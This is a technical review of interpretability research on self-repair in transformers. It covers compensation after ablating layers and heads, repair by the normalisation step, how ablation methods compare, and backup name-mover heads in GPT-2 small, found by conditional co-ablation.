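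| Change in normalisation scale | Left out of compensation | Counted as repair |
| Summary by depth | Slope and R² | Average repair in logits |

A narrow range of direct effects might explain the low R² of the early layers in the Chinchilla model. The result for early heads is more informative because Rushing and Nanda looked at the tokens where each head contributed most, which is where repair should have been easiest to detect. They still found little, though even these contributions may have been small. Rushing and Nanda also appear to have replaced the head's output at every position in the text, while McGrath and colleagues replaced only the output at the last position. Replacing every position could have disrupted later components more and hidden some repair.

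It is harder to say how the repair of single heads adds up to the repair of a layer. Heads in one layer work in parallel, so they can't respond to each other's loss. But after one head is ablated, later components still receive the outputs of the others and may use them to compensate. Ablating the whole layer removes those outputs too, though the larger loss might bring in components that don't respond to a small one. Testing this would require ablating a layer's heads separately and then together on the same tokens, which neither study did.

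The two curves seem to disagree most in the last layer. In the Chinchilla model, the relation between direct and compensatory effects had largely disappeared by that layer, but Rushing and Nanda found repair for heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B. No attention or MLP layer comes after the last heads in Pythia-1B or Pythia-160M, so all of their repair must come from the final normalisation, which McGrath and colleagues' compensatory effect leaves out. In GPT-2 and Llama-7B, one MLP layer follows the last heads and can also contribute to the repair.

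The disagreement also shrinks because the curves measure different things. The curve for heads shows that the model restores a fair amount on average in the last layers. This is compatible with a low R², which means that the amount restored on each prompt has little to do with the direct effect on that prompt.

### Weak evidence in models that read tables

Researchers have also looked for compensation outside language, in tabular foundation models. These are transformers that receive a table of labelled rows, such as patients with and without a disease, and predict the labels of further rows. They train mostly on artificial tables.

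Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026), in *Is One Layer Enough?*, skipped each layer in turn in six such models. They trained a separate decoder for every layer to measure how good the model's prediction would be if it stopped there. After they skipped a middle or later layer, the prediction often got worse at first and then recovered over the following layers, most clearly in TabPFN(v2). They interpret this as self-repair. When they skipped the first layer, the prediction generally did not recover.

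Balef and colleagues used the extra decoders because performance at the final layer can't distinguish self-repair from redundancy, but the intermediate measurements can't fully distinguish them either. Suppose each of six layers adds 1 to the margin between the right and the wrong label, and the performance score reaches its maximum at a margin of 3. The intact model reaches the maximum after layer 3. If layer 2 is missing, the margin after layer 3 is only 2, so performance drops, but layer 4 brings the margin up to 3 and performance recovers. This recovery comes from spare capacity, because each remaining layer still adds 1, as it did in the intact model.

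A follow-up experiment in 2026 therefore measured direct and total effects separately, as McGrath and colleagues had done. It covered four tabular models and 15 datasets, each with two possible labels, and used resample ablation instead of skipping layers. It measured the margin between the correct and the wrong label. For each layer and dataset, the analysis distinguished self-repair, in which the layer contributes directly but the rest of the model compensates for its loss, from redundancy, in which the layer has little direct effect.

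| Share of layer and dataset pairs | TabFM | Mitra | TabICL | LimiX-2M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 78% | 44% | 41% | 16% |
| Repaired | 2% | 2% | 0% | 11% |
| Neither | 20% | 54% | 59% | 73% |

Redundancy was more common than repair in all four models. The total loss was smaller than the direct loss in very few cases, so partial repair was rare too. In three of the models, a line fitted to each layer's direct and compensatory effects had an R² close to zero at every layer. In TabICL, the best-fitting layer had an R² of 0.58 and a slope of −0.41. That slope is hard to interpret because the description of the experiment defines compensation in two ways with opposite signs, but TabICL had no repaired cases, which suggests that the slope doesn't indicate much repair.

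"Redundant" may be too strong for some of these cases. A layer that has little direct effect and whose removal changes little could duplicate another layer's work, or it could be irrelevant to that dataset. Balef and colleagues provide better evidence that the layers of such models do overlapping work. They trained a small model that applied a single layer up to six times in a row, and it performed almost as well as one with six different layers.

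The follow-up weakens the case for self-repair in tabular models but doesn't settle the question. It shares only LimiX-2M and TabICL with the earlier study and leaves out the TabPFN models, where recovery had been clearest. Each fitted line also uses only 15 points, one per dataset, compared with about 1,200 prompts per layer for the Chinchilla model. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* found compensation in a vision model, so the weak tabular result doesn't mean that it occurs only in language models.

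### Recovery from a damaged input

Language models can also tolerate damage to their input text. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, deleted, replaced or misspelled words in questions, or inserted irrelevant sentences, and tested whether five pretrained models with 1 to 32 billion parameters still answered correctly. They also trained two small transformers without MLP layers only on clean number sequences, such as 2, 4, 6, 8, and then tested them on sequences with some numbers corrupted. The larger one, with 10 layers, still predicted the next number correctly about half the time when 40% of the numbers were corrupted.

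Garg and Beck copied activations from a run on the clean input into the run on the corrupted one to see where the damage mattered. In the first layer of the 10-layer model, copying had about 20 times more effect at a corrupted position than at a clean one. A few layers later it had more effect at the clean positions, and near the end almost all of the effect was at the position where the model makes its prediction. The pretrained models showed the same shift, at depths that varied with the task.

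This pattern varies with depth, but it shows where in the text the useful information is at each layer, not that a later layer changed its output to make up for an earlier one. Garg and Beck call recovery from corrupted input and compensation after an ablation "related but distinct" problems.

Corrupting the input is different from ablating a component. In the sequence 2, 4, 0, 8, 10, the third number is wrong, but the input is redundant enough that a model can infer the step from the other numbers and answer 12 with every component doing its usual job. In an ablation, the input is intact and one component's output is missing, so a researcher can compare the lost contribution with the response of the later components. When the input is corrupted, all components may change at once, so there is no single lost contribution to compare their changes with.

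In their experiment closest to an ablation study, Garg and Beck made 4, 6 or all 8 heads in one layer of the 10-layer model spread their attention evenly over the available positions. Averaged over the layers they tried, accuracy on corrupted sequences stayed close to its usual level. This suggests that recovery doesn't depend on any one group of heads, although the average could hide a group that matters. They did not measure direct effects, so the result doesn't show whether other layers compensated for the altered heads or those heads contributed little in the first place.

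### The state of replication

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have repeated the layer-by-layer regression of compensatory effects on direct effects in another language model. DeepMind has not released Chinchilla, so outside researchers can't rerun the original experiment. The follow-up on tabular models used the most similar method but gave a different result.

In *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026) ablated whole layers of another language model, OLMo-1B. They replaced one layer's output with zeros and measured the change in support for the correct token at each later layer. They report a Hydra effect in OLMo-1B and in models trained on artificial text generated by a hierarchical grammar, but not in a model trained on text where each token depends only on the few tokens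 before it.

Their score differs from the compensatory effect in an important way. Let h(l) be the residual stream after layer l and h′(l) the same stream after an earlier layer k has been ablated. As their notation suggests, the score is then

Hydra score(k, l) = average of [h′(l)·w − h(l)·w]

The stream includes both the loss of layer k and the later layers' response to it. If layer k contributed 1 unit of support and later layers restored 0.7, the score at the end of the model would be −0.3. The score would be positive only if later layers restored more than 1 unit. Rohweder and colleagues summarise each model by its highest score over all pairs of layers, so a single pair can determine the result. The highest score can show that strong compensation exists somewhere in OLMo-1B, but not how closely compensation follows the direct effect at each depth.

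The opposition between neighbouring layers that Patrawala and colleagues found in undamaged models doesn't count as a replication either. It was absent in GPT-2, where Rushing and Nanda found self-repair after ablating single heads, so at least some self-repair must occur without this general opposition.

Ahmad and colleagues tested more directly whether responses are proportional to a loss, but only for small groups of units on true and false statements. For whole layers, the claim that compensation closely follows the direct effect still depends on results from the Chinchilla model. Researchers could ablate whole layers in the seven models from the study of single heads, all of which are available to them, and fit the same lines, first on prompts about facts and then on general text. If the relation were strong on prompts about facts but weak on general text, the 92% figure would be largely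 due to the choice of prompts.

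## How much of the compensation comes from the ablation method and the normalisation step?

All the self-repair for last-layer heads in Pythia-160M comes from the final normalisation. This surprised Rushing and Nanda, who had expected later heads and MLP layers to produce nearly all the self-repair in their experiments. The finding matters for other measurements of compensation because a response to an ablation may come from how the researcher altered the model and play no role in its ordinary use.

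### How division restores a lost contribution

When an ablation shortens the residual stream, the final normalisation divides by a smaller scale and enlarges everything that is left. Rushing and Nanda derive the result for a head that no other component can respond to. With σ and σ′ for the scales before and after the ablation,

change in logit = (σ/σ′ − 1)·logit + (σ/σ′)·ΔDE

The first term is the amplification of the original logit. The second is the change in the head's own contribution, which the division also amplifies. Suppose the answer logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5, the replacement contributes nothing, and σ/σ′ is 1.02. The first term adds 0.2 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31. A researcher who expected a fall of 0.5 would record self-repair of 0.19, or 38% of the loss, even though no other component changed its output.

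Subtracting ΔDE from both sides leaves only the repair, which is the term N in the earlier formula for the total effect:

normalisation repair = (σ/σ′ − 1)·(logit + ΔDE)

The repair is therefore proportional to the logit that remains after the ablation, not to the contribution removed. With the same logit and scale ratio, ablating a head that contributed 0.1 would produce a repair of 0.198, almost twice the loss, while ablating a head that contributed 2 would produce a repair of 0.16, or 8% of the loss. Heads that contribute more may also change the stream's length more, but the relationship is weak, because a head can write a long vector that contributes little to the answer's logit.

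The division also amplifies the logits of all other tokens. If the correct token's logit is 10 higher than a rival's, scaling both by 1.02 widens the gap by 0.2. Measuring the difference between two logits, as Gupta and colleagues do, therefore doesn't remove the effect.

### Why ablation usually shortens the stream

Let h be the head's output and r the rest of the stream. The squared length of the intact stream is |r|² + 2r·h + |h|², and zero ablation changes it to |r|². This shortens the stream unless 2r·h is negative enough to outweigh |h|². Rushing and Nanda suggest that the outputs of different components often point in similar directions, especially on tokens where the head contributes a lot, because other components are probably predicting the same token. The head's output on unrelated text is unlikely to share that direction, so replacing h with it doesn't restore the lost length.

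The test used head L11H2 in the last layer of Pythia-160M, which was chosen because it demonstrates the effect well. Among the 2% of a million tokens where the head contributed most, σ/σ′ was above 1 on 90.66% of tokens under resample ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. These percentages don't measure the size of the change, since a ratio of 1.001 counts as much as one of 1.05.

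The amount restored depends on how much the ablation shortens the stream. For another head in that layer, zero ablation shortened it by around 5%. In the example with a logit of 10, a 5% reduction gives a ratio of about 1.053, which restores the entire 0.5. A larger reduction would make the logit rise after the model lost a helpful head, and Rushing and Nanda observed such rises under zero ablation.

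An invented example shows why the methods differ. Suppose the rest of the stream has length 20, and the head's output has two parts at right angles to each other:

- a constant part that the head writes on every prompt, with length 2 and a cosine of 0.5 with the rest of the stream
- a part specific to this prompt, with length 1 and a cosine of 0.3 with the rest of the stream

A head's output is the sum of its mean across inputs and a part specific to the current input. Zero ablation removes both parts, and mean ablation removes only the input-specific part. Resample ablation replaces that part with one from another input, which we assume here has the same length and is at right angles to everything else. In this example, the answer logit is 10, and the head contributes 0.5 to it, all through the input-specific part.

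| Replacement | Stream length | σ/σ′ | Change in logit | Apparent repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.38 | 1 | 0 | – |
| Zero | 20.00 | 1.069 | +0.15 | 0.65 |
| Mean | 21.07 | 1.015 | −0.36 | 0.14 |
| Resample | 21.10 | 1.013 | −0.37 | 0.13 |

The head loses the same contribution in all three cases, but zero ablation produces more than four times as much apparent repair as the other methods. Real heads don't always follow this pattern. In the last layer of GPT-2 Small, Rushing and Nanda found that zero ablation changed the scale much more than the other methods for one head, while all three had similar effects for another.

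### Where the figure of 30% comes from

Rushing and Nanda estimated how much normalisation contributes in general by ablating single heads with resampling. They subtracted the changes in the direct effects of all later heads and MLP layers from the total self-repair and attributed the remainder to normalisation. In most of their models, this remainder was around 30% of the ablated head's direct effect in many layers.

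They call this figure a rough indication, mainly because they had to select tokens and clip each percentage to between 0 and 100 before averaging. Suppose normalisation repairs −150%, 0%, 20% and 400% of the direct effect on four tokens. The plain average is 67.5%, but the average after clipping is 30%.

The clipped average therefore doesn't show that normalisation typically restores 30% of a loss, because the average would be the same if normalisation restored more than the whole loss on three tokens in ten and nothing on the rest. Rushing and Nanda point out that this is partly what happened, since the repair on many tokens was larger than the direct effect.

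The paper also describes the percentage both as a share of the direct effect and as a share of the self-repair, but the calculation divides by the direct effect. If all sources together restored 60% of a head's direct effect, and normalisation restored 30% of the direct effect, normalisation would account for half of the self-repair.

### Smaller shares in two studies from 2026

Ahmad and colleagues checked whether normalisation could explain the responses they had found in models that judge statements true or false. They had produced those responses by moving the activations of one or two neurons towards their values on the matching statement with the opposite answer, and in some runs far beyond those values. For the check, they measured the length of the final stream on 50 pairs of statements in each of three models. The scale ratio ranged from 0.89 to 1.16.

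If only the scale had changed, the contribution of every later neuron would be multiplied by this ratio. They compared that prediction with the measured response of one later neuron in each model, on true and false statements and at two strengths of intervention. The prediction had the wrong sign in six of the twelve comparisons. In the other six, it accounted for at most 4.5% of the response, and that maximum came from an intervention four times as large as the natural difference between the paired statements. When the altered neurons stayed within that difference, the largest share was 0.6%.

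Sign changes are stronger evidence than the percentages, because multiplying a contribution by a positive ratio can't change its sign. On true statements, one neuron in Gemma 2 9B went from lowering the verdict score by 1.42 to raising it by 0.47.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* tested the same explanation by holding normalisation fixed. It ablated the three heads in GPT-2 small that normally copy the correct name, then ranked the other heads by how much more removing each one mattered after that ablation. It then repeated this with every LayerNorm in the model, not just the final one, dividing by the number it had used in the intact run. With normalisation fixed, the chance that one of the eight known backup heads ranked above a randomly chosen other head rose from 0.941 to 0.983.

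Without normalisation, the backup heads kept 81% of their growth in importance, while the average growth of the other heads fell from about zero to clearly below zero. Normalisation had therefore been raising the scores of both groups, but those of the other heads by more, so removing it widened the gap between them.

### Why 30%, 19% and 4.5% can all be right

The three studies divide by different quantities.

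| Study | Intervention | Quantity that normalisation might explain | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rushing and Nanda | One head, resampled | The head's direct effect | About 30%, after clipping |
| *Conditional Co-Ablation* | Three heads, set to zero | Growth in importance of eight backup heads | About 19% |
| Ahmad and colleagues | One or two neurons, moved towards the opposite answer | One later neuron's change in contribution | At most 4.5% |

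The largest difference is in what the scale multiplies. A ratio of 1.02 adds 0.2 to an answer logit of 10, which is 40% of a direct effect of 0.5. The same ratio changes the contribution of a neuron at −1.42 by −0.03, which is less than 2% of the size of that neuron's measured response of +1.89. So normalisation can restore much of a head's lost effect at the output while explaining almost none of any one later neuron's response.

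The interventions also affect the stream's length differently. Ablation removes a vector or replaces it with an unrelated one, which usually shortens the stream. Ahmad and colleagues instead inserted the activation that belongs to the opposite answer. A small change of this kind can shorten the stream, but a large enough one lengthens it, because the inserted vector's squared length grows with the square of the change. They state that their check does not apply to ablations that delete an output, and that these still need a fixed scale.

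Depth also contributes to the difference. The 30% estimate includes heads at the very end of a model, where normalisation may be the only possible source of repair. The altered neuron in Llama 3 8B was in layer 18 of 32, so many later neurons could respond, and the study examined ones that responded strongly.

### Internal states that no prompt produces

An ablation can make more than the length of the stream unusual. Rushing and Nanda warn that it may produce a combination of activations that no input could. The model was never trained on such states, so the way later layers respond to them may reveal little about how those layers normally work. Rushing and Nanda suspect that other cases of self-repair may also be side effects, like normalisation repair, but they don't claim that all self-repair is.

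Ahmad and colleagues point out that neurons specialised for a task rarely have an activation near zero when they favour no particular answer. Setting such a neuron to zero can therefore make it favour one answer instead of removing its information.

Mean ablation keeps the part of a component's output that is the same on every prompt, which usually keeps the stream closer to its normal length. But the component may never actually output its average. If a head writes +2 on half of all prompts and −2 on the other half, its average is zero. Ahmad and colleagues compared replacement values with each neuron's values on a pair of matched statements, using a scale on which the two values are +1 and −1 and their midpoint is 0. With equal numbers of true and false statements, the mean fell at 0 on average, but for some pairs it was as far away as 5.1, because the two values were close together and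 both far from the mean.

Under resample ablation, the replacement output is realistic, but its combination with the rest of the stream may not be. A head might write information about Paris while the rest of the stream concerns Rome, so later layers have to process contradictory information rather than missing information. The replacement can also fail to remove anything. On the scale used by Ahmad and colleagues, a replacement from a statement with the same answer falls near +1, where the neuron already was, while one from a statement with the opposite answer falls near −1. An average over many replacements then mixes ablations that did almost nothing with ones that inserted the opposite signal, which can distort the result unless later layers respond in proportion to the change.

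### What optimal ablation changes

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation for Interpretability*, proposed a fourth method. It replaces a component's output with one constant vector, the same for all prompts, and chooses the vector that makes the ablated model's average loss as low as possible:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of loss(x, a) over prompts x

Zero and mean ablation also insert constants, so neither can do less average damage than a* on the same prompts. Resample ablation can't do less either if the replacement is chosen independently of the prompt, because its average loss is an average over many fixed replacements, each of which does at least as much average damage as a*. Optimal ablation therefore removes the damage that comes from a badly chosen replacement and keeps the damage that no constant can avoid.

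That makes it useful for testing whether the model depends on a component's prompt-specific output, but it can mislead in a study of compensation. The best constant may itself raise the logits of common answers. A researcher who assumed that it was neutral would count this as self-repair, so the calculation has to use the measured change in the component's direct effect. The search also favours constants that make later layers respond in ways that reduce the loss, so a small total effect might reflect a response that the replacement was chosen to produce. The search doesn't require a* to resemble a real output either, so the least damaging state can still be unnatural.

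### How the choice of method could alter the depth profile

Rushing and Nanda plotted normalisation repair by layer only for resample ablation and found it was considerable mainly in later layers. Because the residual stream grows with depth, an early head's output is only a small part of the final stream, so removing it has little direct effect on the stream's length and therefore on the normalisation scale. An early ablation can still change the scale indirectly, by altering what later layers write.

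The following claims about the other methods are inferences. Zero ablation also removes the constant part of an output, which later layers may rely on. In an early layer, this could disrupt many later layers and reduce the compensatory effect. In a late layer, few layers are left to disrupt, but the shorter residual stream vector inflates any measure that counts normalisation as repair. Zero ablation would therefore tend to exaggerate a rise in self-repair with depth. Mean and resample ablation should distort the depth profile less. Optimal ablation should reduce early disruption the most, because it minimises damage directly.

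*Conditional Co-Ablation* compared four ablation methods in one circuit, replacing a head's output with zeros, its mean, a resampled output, or random vectors with the same mean and spread as its real outputs. Across the four methods, the chance that a known backup head ranked above another head stayed between 0.941 and 0.974. This suggests that the choice of method has less effect on which heads respond than on how much repair is measured. All eight backups are in the last three of twelve layers, so the comparison gives little evidence about how compensation varies with depth.

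Final normalisation can't explain the 92% figure at layer 23 of the Chinchilla model, because McGrath and colleagues calculate the compensatory effect with the final scale held fixed. Normalisation inside the model could still contribute. Each later layer normalises its input, so if an ablation shortens the residual stream, normalisation enlarges what remains, and any resulting change in the layer's output counts as compensation. But if an MLP layer lowers the answer's logit, enlarging its input should, roughly, make it lower the logit more. When layer 23 was ablated, the MLP layers that lower the logit did so less, so internal rescaling probably doesn't explain most of that result.

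### Controls that narrow down the cause

Rushing and Nanda suggest holding normalisation fixed, patching single paths instead of whole outputs, or avoiding zero ablation. To isolate the effect of the final normalisation, one can ablate a head while holding all later components at their intact outputs, once letting the normalisation scale change and once keeping it fixed. The difference between the two answer logits is the repair due to the scale alone. Fixing only the final scale still lets the scales in the internal normalisation steps change, so a study of later layers should fix those too, as *Conditional Co-Ablation* did. *Conditional Co-Ablation* first checked that replaying the recorded scales in an intact run reproduced the original logits to within 0.001.

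Fixing the normalisation scale is also an intervention. If the residual stream's norm has shrunk from 21.4 to 20 and the model still divides by the old scale, the next layer receives a shorter input than it ever would in normal use. It is therefore worth reporting the result with both fixed and recomputed scales.

A second control removes other components that do similar damage. *Conditional Co-Ablation* searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name-copying heads in depth, damage to the answer, and how far their removal shifted the model's output. The chance that a known backup head ranked above another head was about 0.40 after removing these matched sets, compared with about 0.94 after removing the name-copying heads. The backups were therefore not responding to just any damage of that size.

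It also matters whether a head's response to ablation helps the model answer correctly. With the three name-copying heads ablated, fixing the outputs of the eight backup heads at their values before ablation lowered the model's preference for the correct name by a further 0.57 logits. Doing the same to eight random heads lowered it by 0.27 logits on average (standard deviation 0.37), so the comparison doesn't establish how much more the backup heads contribute than random heads.

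These controls can rule out rescaling and a general reaction to damage, but they can't show that training favoured a response because it compensates. Repeating the measurements in an untrained network of the same design would help, since any repair that appears there doesn't come from training. Even normalisation repair might be weaker in such a network, because the alignment between heads that predict the same token comes from training.

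## Can idle attention heads take over from removed ones?

The backup heads of GPT-2 small are the best-studied heads that take over from ablated ones. Wang and colleagues discovered them while tracing how the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Later experiments on the same task measured these heads' contributions before and after the ablation and showed that not all of them behave like backups.

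### How GPT-2 small picks the name

A model can solve the task by finding all the names in the sentence, discarding any name that occurs twice, and outputting the one that is left. Wang and colleagues identified 26 heads that together do roughly this. Some detect that "John" is repeated, and others use this signal to steer the attention of later heads away from "John". Three late heads, called name movers, then attend mainly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output. With layers and heads numbered from 0, the name movers are L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0.

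To check that these heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues passed the representation of a name through each head's weights, as if the head were attending to that name alone. The name was among the five highest-scoring tokens in more than 95% of 1,000 samples for each of the three name movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

Before any ablation, the model preferred the correct name in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences, by an average margin of 3.56 logits. Wang and colleagues then replaced the name movers' outputs with averages over similar sentences that contained three different names. These averages preserve the information that a name should come next, but not which name. The margin barely fell, so they looked for heads that now contributed directly to it and chose eight whose direct effect exceeded 2%. All eight are in the last three layers.

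### Which heads fill the gap?

*Conditional Co-Ablation* repeated the experiment with zero ablation and a single sentence template. Removing the name movers lowered the margin by only 0.28 logits, from 2.57 to 2.29. The table shows what each group of heads contributed directly to the margin.

| Heads | Intact model | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backups | +0.57 | +1.68 |
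| 133 other heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |
| Whole model, including MLP layers | 2.57 | 2.29 |

The backup heads tripled their contribution after the ablation, but as a group they were already active before it, and some researchers argue that such heads are active even when no head has been removed. Individual backups can be nearly idle, however. L10H6, for example, contributed 0.07 logits in the intact model and 0.21 after the ablation.

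The eight backups also account for only about half of the recovery. They gained 1.11 logits, while the other 133 heads gained 1.16. The gain in the other heads comes partly from two "negative name movers", which normally push against the correct name. Some of both gains may come from the final normalisation, since each run's contributions were divided by that run's own scale.

The backups respond gradually to the loss of the name movers. When *Conditional Co-Ablation* reduced the name movers' outputs in steps of 25%, the average damage from ablating one backup rose steadily, from 0.047 logits with the name movers intact to 0.104 with their outputs at zero. If the backups responded only to a complete failure, the damage would have jumped when the outputs reached zero.

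### Why testing one head at a time misses backups

Suppose a model's output is the larger of two parts, max(a, b), and both parts equal 1. Removing either part leaves the output at 1 because the other is still there, but removing both lowers it to 0. A researcher who tested each part separately would conclude that neither matters, although together they produce the whole output. When a and b can only be 0 or 1, max(a, b) is the same as a logical OR.

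The pairwise interaction measures what the separate tests miss. Let loss(A) be the fall in the output when the parts in A are removed. Then

interaction(a, b) = loss(a and b) − loss(a) − loss(b)

The next table compares three ways of combining the parts when both equal 1.

| Output | Loss without a | Loss without b | Loss without both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
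| max(a, b) | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| a × b | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

A positive interaction means that removing one part makes the other more important, as when one is a backup for the other. A negative interaction means that the parts depend on each other, so removing the second does less harm once the first is gone.

The same calculation works for groups of heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* ablated the name movers and the backups in GPT-2 small one head at a time, then together.

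| Heads removed | Sum of the separate losses | Loss when removed together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all 11 heads did 1.9 times as much damage as expected from the separate losses. The interaction between the two groups is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72 logits. Removing the backups lowers the margin by 0.30 logits while the name movers work, and by 1.02 once they are gone. Removing a random set of the same size produced hardly any such excess. Even without all 11 heads, about half of the original margin remained, so other components must also support the correct name.

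Testing every pair of heads can still miss compensation among three or more. If the output is the maximum of three equal contributions, removing any one or two of them changes nothing, so every pairwise interaction is zero. The output changes only when all three are removed. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three, and the number keeps growing for larger groups.

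### Looking for heads that become important

*Conditional Co-Ablation* avoids searching all these groups by starting from a known set of heads, called the primary set. Its method, also called conditional co-ablation, ablates each remaining head twice, first in the intact model and then with the primary set removed. It ranks these heads by how much their effect grows between the two.

Let z be the logits of the intact model for all tokens, and let z(A) be the logits with the heads in A ablated. For a primary set S and another head u, the two effects are

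effect of u in the intact model = z − z(u)

effect of u without S = z(S) − z(S and u)

Each effect is a list of changes, one for each token in the vocabulary. To turn such a list v into a single size, the method takes its variance, weighting each token by the probability p that the intact model gives it:

size(v) = average over prompts of Σ p·(v − v̄)²

Here v̄ is the weighted mean of the changes. Subtracting it removes any shift that affects all logits equally, which wouldn't alter the model's probabilities. The score is

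score(u) = size(effect without S) − size(effect in the intact model)

A dormant backup head scores high because its effect is small before the removal and large afterwards, while a head that matters equally in both conditions scores zero, however important it is.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* proves that some measurements on the intact model can't identify an idle backup head. The proof uses an output of the form q + (1 − q)·b, where q is 1 while the primary set works and 0 after its removal, and b is the backup's activation. When q = 1, the output doesn't depend on b, so ablating the backup changes nothing and the gradient with respect to b is zero. An irrelevant head with the same activation would give the same measurements. When q = 0, the output equals b.

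This result covers scores based on a head's own activation, gradient and single-ablation effect. It doesn't rule out identifying backups from other signals in the intact model, especially if a real backup is only partly dormant. In GPT-2 small, the backups attend to the correct name about six times as strongly as other heads do, which is enough to identify most of them.

The score measures how much a head's effect changes after the primary set is removed. This change equals the sum of all the head's interactions with that set, including those that involve three or more heads. In the example of three equal parts, removing two of them as the primary set reveals the third, which no pairwise test could detect.

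### How well the method finds the backups

The test on GPT-2 small used the three name movers as the primary set and the eight known backups as the heads to find. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Ranking | AUC |
|---|---|
| Best gradient-based score on the intact model | 0.665 |
| Size of effect with name movers removed | 0.758 |
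| Growth in effect (conditional co-ablation) | 0.941 |
| Growth in effect, after removing matched wrong sets | about 0.40 |

Comparing the second and third rows is the most informative, because both methods are given the name movers. Measuring effects only in the damaged model finds both heads that are generally important and heads that became important after the damage. Subtracting each head's effect in the intact model separates the two groups. The last row gives the earlier control, which removed other heads to cause similar damage.

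Despite the AUC of 0.941, only four of the eight known backups were among the eight highest-ranked heads. A much simpler method did almost as well, with an AUC of 0.93. It ranks heads by how strongly their outputs vary with the name movers' outputs across prompts in the intact model. Conditional co-ablation therefore isn't the only way to find these backups, but it directly tests whether a head becomes more important when others are removed.

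*Conditional Co-Ablation* also tested whether the heads it selects fill a gap in the known circuit. It kept only the heads of a circuit active, removed the name movers, and compared the resulting change in the margin with the change in the full model. For a circuit without the backups, the two changes differed by 0.47 logits. Adding the eight highest-ranked heads reduced the difference to 0.24, whereas adding random heads left it at about 0.50. Adding the heads with the largest effects in the damaged model reduced it further, to 0.18, although that ranking is worse at finding the known backups. A circuit can therefore match the full model's response without containing the right heads.

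The tests on eight other models used induction heads instead of name movers, with each model's four strongest induction heads as the primary set. In all eight models, removing ten further heads chosen by conditional co-ablation did more damage than removing ten random ones. The ratio averaged 6.7, or about 3.6 without Qwen2.5-7B, where it was 22. A gradient-based method using only the intact model averaged 6.9. These results don't show that the chosen heads had been dormant, because removing heads that were important from the start would also do a lot of damage.

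The largest practical limitation is that the researcher must supply the primary set. The set can be incomplete, since the method still reached an AUC of 0.94 when given only one of the three name movers. Unrelated heads do more harm, and including four of them lowered the AUC to 0.74. For a behaviour that nobody has studied, the researcher would first have to find the primary heads by another method, which may miss heads whose loss the model compensates for.

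### Interactions inside ordinary patching results

Patching one head at a time can also misjudge heads that are active in the intact model. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, compared the two directions of patching, the loss from corrupting a head in a clean run and the gain from restoring it in a corrupted run. They show that

loss from corrupting = gain from restoring + interaction

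In this equation, the interaction is between the head and everything else that later layers receive. If Y is the output, with the state of the head given first and the state of everything else second, then

interaction = Y(clean, clean) − Y(clean, corrupted) − Y(corrupted, clean) + Y(corrupted, corrupted)

In the example max(a, b), where a and b are both 1 and corrupting either sets it to 0, restoring a in a corrupted run gains 1, but corrupting it in a clean run loses nothing. The interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. Backups give a negative value here, whereas the pairwise interaction was positive, because this formula measures how much more a part contributes when the other is intact than when it is corrupted.

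The interaction term can be large. For the name mover head L9H9, it was −2.28 logits. Restoring this head gained 2.58 logits, more than for any other head in the model, but because of the interaction, corrupting it lost only 0.29 logits, which placed it twelfth when heads were ranked by loss.

The size of the interaction depends on how different the two prompts are. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that it can't exceed the product of three numbers:

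- the distance between the head's clean and patched outputs
- the distance between the clean and corrupted versions of everything else
- the maximum curvature of the later computation, meaning how far it departs from a straight line

If the later computation is linear, the interaction is zero at any distance. When six heads in GPT-2 small were moved gradually from their clean to their corrupted outputs, the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved.

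The two measures therefore agree when the original and corrupted prompts are similar. Their rank correlation was 0.996 when the corrupted prompt only changed one word between singular and plural. On the task with Mary and John, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names and 0.509 when it contained three unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with three unrelated names was 0.15.

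Using very similar prompts doesn't fully solve the problem, because the corrupted prompt also determines what the experiment can detect. If the names are only swapped, one name still occurs twice, so the signal that a name is repeated is the same in both prompts. With swapped names, none of the circuit's four induction heads ranked among the top 26, but one ranked second when the corrupted prompt used three unrelated names.

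### Some "backup" heads hardly respond

Vaidvanathan and colleagues also measured how the effect of each backup head changed when they ablated the name movers. The effects of L9H0, L10H1 and L10H10, three heads that Wang and colleagues had described as similar to name movers, changed by at most 0.02 logits. But the loss from ablating L10H2 rose from 0.05 to 0.31 logits, and L11H2 went from hindering the correct answer to supporting it.

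L9H0 runs in parallel with L9H6 and L9H9, and before L10H0, so ablating them can't change its output. It was probably listed because its direct effect was above the threshold after the ablation, not because that effect had grown. A head like this does the same job as the name movers whether or not they are ablated, which would also fit the view that successive layers keep refining one guess.

The list of eight is therefore an imperfect reference for tests such as the one in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. A method that ranks heads by growth should rank L9H0 low, but the AUC counts that as an error. *Conditional Co-Ablation* also used a second list of five heads, chosen without removing the name movers, and the AUC rose to 0.983. Only three of these five heads are on the original list.

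### A search that found almost no backups

Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, looked for backups on a different task in GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B. They used pairs of prompts such as "The bridge was inspected by the", which calls for a person, and "The bridge was flooded by the", which calls for a thing or an event. In each model, they found a set of connections between components that restored at least 85% of the difference between the two prompts.

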